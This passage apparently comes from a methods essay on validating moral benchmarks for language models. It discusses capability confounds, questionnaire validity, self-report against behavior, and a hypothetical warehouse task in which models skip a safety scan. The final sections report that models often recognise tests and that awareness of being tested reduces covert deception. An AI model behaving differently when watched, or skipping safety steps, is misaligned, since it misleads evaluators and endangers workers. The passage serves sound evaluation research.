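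A factor model extends this idea to many tests at once. It treats each score as the result of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test:

> Score on test *i* = sum over abilities of (loading of test *i* × ability) + error on test *i*

A loading is the weight of an ability in a test. A researcher has some reason to treat moral judgment as distinct if moral tests load on an ability of their own, but not if they load only on the ability behind the arithmetic and sarcasm tests.

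Kearns fitted models of this kind to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. The tasks correlated with one another at 0.64 on average. In the ordinary factor model, a single factor explained 72 percent of the variation that the tasks shared and was related to the open models' number of parameters (*R*² = 0.47). Kearns then let model size influence the abilities directly and, because scores on multiple-choice tests level off near the guessing rate and near 100 percent, replaced the straight line with an S-shaped curve. With both changes, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation.

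Kearns attributes the dominant factor to model size, but the S-shaped model without size gave almost the same division, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split because of the curve rather than the inclusion of size. Including size did improve two indices that reward a good fit with few parameters.

Size is also an incomplete measure of capability. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models of the same size still differed in something that helps with many tasks. A benchmark author should probably control for a general capability score, like the one Ren and colleagues used, rather than size, especially since many companies don't publish their models' sizes. None of Kearns's 19 tasks was meant to test ethics or safety, so the study provides a method for moral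 benchmarks but no findings about them.

A high correlation with capability is a serious problem for a benchmark that claims to measure good values, but it does not refute every claim. On a severity benchmark, stronger models may be better at recognizing how grave an injury is, which the author can check with the harm ratings. If more capable models rate the injury as more severe, but each rated point has the same effect on their verdicts, then capability helps models read the scenario and does not change how much weight they give severity.

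### From the questionnaire to advice

Jung and colleagues also compared models' answers to the morality questionnaire with their advice on 227 dilemmas from a published collection and from Reddit, such as whether to confront a friend who refuses to shower. They used GPT-4o to classify whether each answer favored the action that fits the relevant foundation. If the questionnaire were valid in this sense, models that score higher on authority should more often advise people to respect it. Centaur was excluded because it did not follow the instructions well enough. Across the remaining 16 models, the correlation between questionnaire and advice was negative or weakly positive for all five foundations.

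The models' advice varied so little that the questionnaire had almost nothing to predict.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Lowest and highest model | Difference in dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 60 | 23% and 34% | About 7 |
| Purity | 44 | 39% and 57% | About 8 |
| Fairness | 43 | 59% and 71% | About 5 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 32% and 46% | About 6 |
| Care | 37 | 44% and 64% | About 7 |

GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 88 of the 100 answers checked. At that rate, it would mislabel about five of the 43 dilemmas. Some of those errors would affect all models equally and leave their ranking unchanged, but the rest could easily change the order of models that differ by so little.

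The answer key is also open to dispute. In one dilemma, an employee must decide whether to report a colleague who does poor work, and the key treats reporting him as the loyal choice. Loyalty could also be a reasonable basis for a response that protects him. These weak correlations are therefore poor evidence that the questionnaire failed, although they don't show that it works.

The results for racism are more worrying. Jung and colleagues asked models to recommend neighborhoods to white and Black people moving to a new city, and measured how much better off the neighborhoods recommended to white people were. Models that appeared less racist on the questionnaire tended to show a larger gap.

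Capability may explain part of this. The gap was 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B and 2.56 for Gemma 3 12B, and it rose from 0.86 to 3.21 between the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models. A very small model may have too little information about the neighborhoods to steer anyone, while a large one has enough and can also predict which questionnaire answers people approve of. Questionnaire scores would then improve with capability while steering got worse. Whatever the cause, anyone who used the questionnaire to choose a fair housing assistant would tend to choose a less fair one.

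### Self-description and behavior in 25 models

A questionnaire written for people may contain the wrong questions for a language model. Contreras tested this explanation by writing 300 items about habits typical of chatbots. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, each with an internal reliability of at least 0.93. The models then responded to 20 everyday prompts, five times each. Three language models rated all 2,500 responses, and a panel of 151 people rated 300 of them.

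| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were only weakly related to that behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Noise in the human ratings does not explain the result for guardedness, because people rated that trait more reliably than any other. Even self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

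The 95 percent interval for the average correlation with human ratings runs from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even a moderate average relationship. Results for single traits are much less certain. The interval for verbosity, for example, runs from −0.18 to 0.70.

In the row for responsiveness, the questionnaire's correlation was 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but 0.18 with human ratings of the same trait. A researcher who had only the model judges would probably have declared the questionnaire valid. Contreras treats this difference cautiously because it comes from a single test without correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = .04). Still, an author who uses a language model to grade moral advice should also have people grade a sample, and check that both sets of grades give the same result when compared with the benchmark.

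None of the five traits is moral, and describing oneself differs from judging someone else. A model that calls itself brief and then writes 900 words has described itself falsely. But a model may be sincere when it condemns the roofer for skipping the barrier, even if it then acts badly by skipping a safety check itself.

### Hypothetical and real choices in people

People's moral judgments can also differ from their actions. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets led participants to believe that five mice were about to receive an electric shock. Participants could press a button to direct the shock to a single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked. Of the people who faced this choice, 84 percent pressed the button, while 66 percent of those who only imagined it said they would. The participants had also answered hypothetical dilemmas, and their answers did not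 predict who would press the button.

The 18-point difference and the failure of hypothetical answers to predict real decisions are separate problems. If everyone were simply somewhat more willing to act in reality, hypothetical answers could still identify who was most willing, so the failure to predict is the more serious problem for a test. But the experiment recorded one decision per person, and most people made the same one, which leaves little variation to predict.

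The hypothetical answers predicted some of what people felt and thought about the real decision, so they measured something real, though not the choice itself. This supports treating judgment and action as different constructs, at least in people. For models, a difference between the two is only one possible explanation for a poor match between scores and behavior, and an author should not use it to excuse a bad test.

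### A behavioral comparison for severity

The behavior compared with a benchmark score has to match what the benchmark claims to measure. For a severity benchmark, that is how much the model's conduct changes with the severity of the injury, not how well it behaves overall. In an invented example, a model manages orders in a warehouse and can meet a deadline by skipping a safety scan. In one version of the task, skipping the scan could leave a worker with a bruise, and in the other, with a spinal injury. On the benchmark, all three models below rated the grave injury 1.8 points more wrong than the slight one.

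| | Skips the scan, risk of a bruise | Skips the scan, risk of a spinal injury | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Model B | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Model A's conduct fits its score. Model C never skips the scan, so the task can't show whether severity affects its conduct, and the author needs a more tempting shortcut. With 200 runs of each version, the margin of error for model B is about 10 points, so severity probably has little effect on what it does in this task. The author would need more tasks to draw a conclusion about its conduct in general.

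Model B may have missed the risk while processing the orders. To check, the author can read its working notes or ask it at the end of some runs what could happen to the worker. If it missed the injury, the task failed as a test, just as a scenario does when the model misses the edit. If it correctly describes the spinal injury and says that skipping the scan would be wrong, but skips it anyway, its judgment and conduct differ. Control tasks in which only goods are at risk, like the furniture scenarios in ManagerBench, would show whether models A and C protect people specifically or avoid damage of any kind.

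Model B's behavior refutes any argument that uses its verdicts to show it is safe to run a warehouse. The claim about the verdicts themselves is unaffected, because the construct statement excludes what the model does when it can act.

### When a model recognizes the test

Behavior in a test may also differ from behavior in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. A score of 0.83 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time.

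Recognizing a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that making models more aware that they were being tested reduced covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and making them less aware increased such actions. The study concerned deception, so the effect may be larger or smaller for decisions about injuries.

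For a severity benchmark, a model's recognition that it is being tested can distort the comparison with behavior in either direction. If the model recognizes both the roofer story and the warehouse task as tests, it may respond carefully to both, and the close match would not carry over to a real warehouse. If it recognizes only the story, the match may look worse than it would if the model treated both alike.

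Asking the model in a separate request whether a text looks like a test can identify the most obvious items. To isolate how recognizing a test affects the model's conduct, the author should keep the injury and the shortcut the same and vary only the cues, for example by replacing "Company X" and a round-numbered order with the names, typing errors and irrelevant messages of a real warehouse. If severity affects the model's conduct differently in the two versions, the author should report the result from the more realistic one as the better guide to ordinary use.
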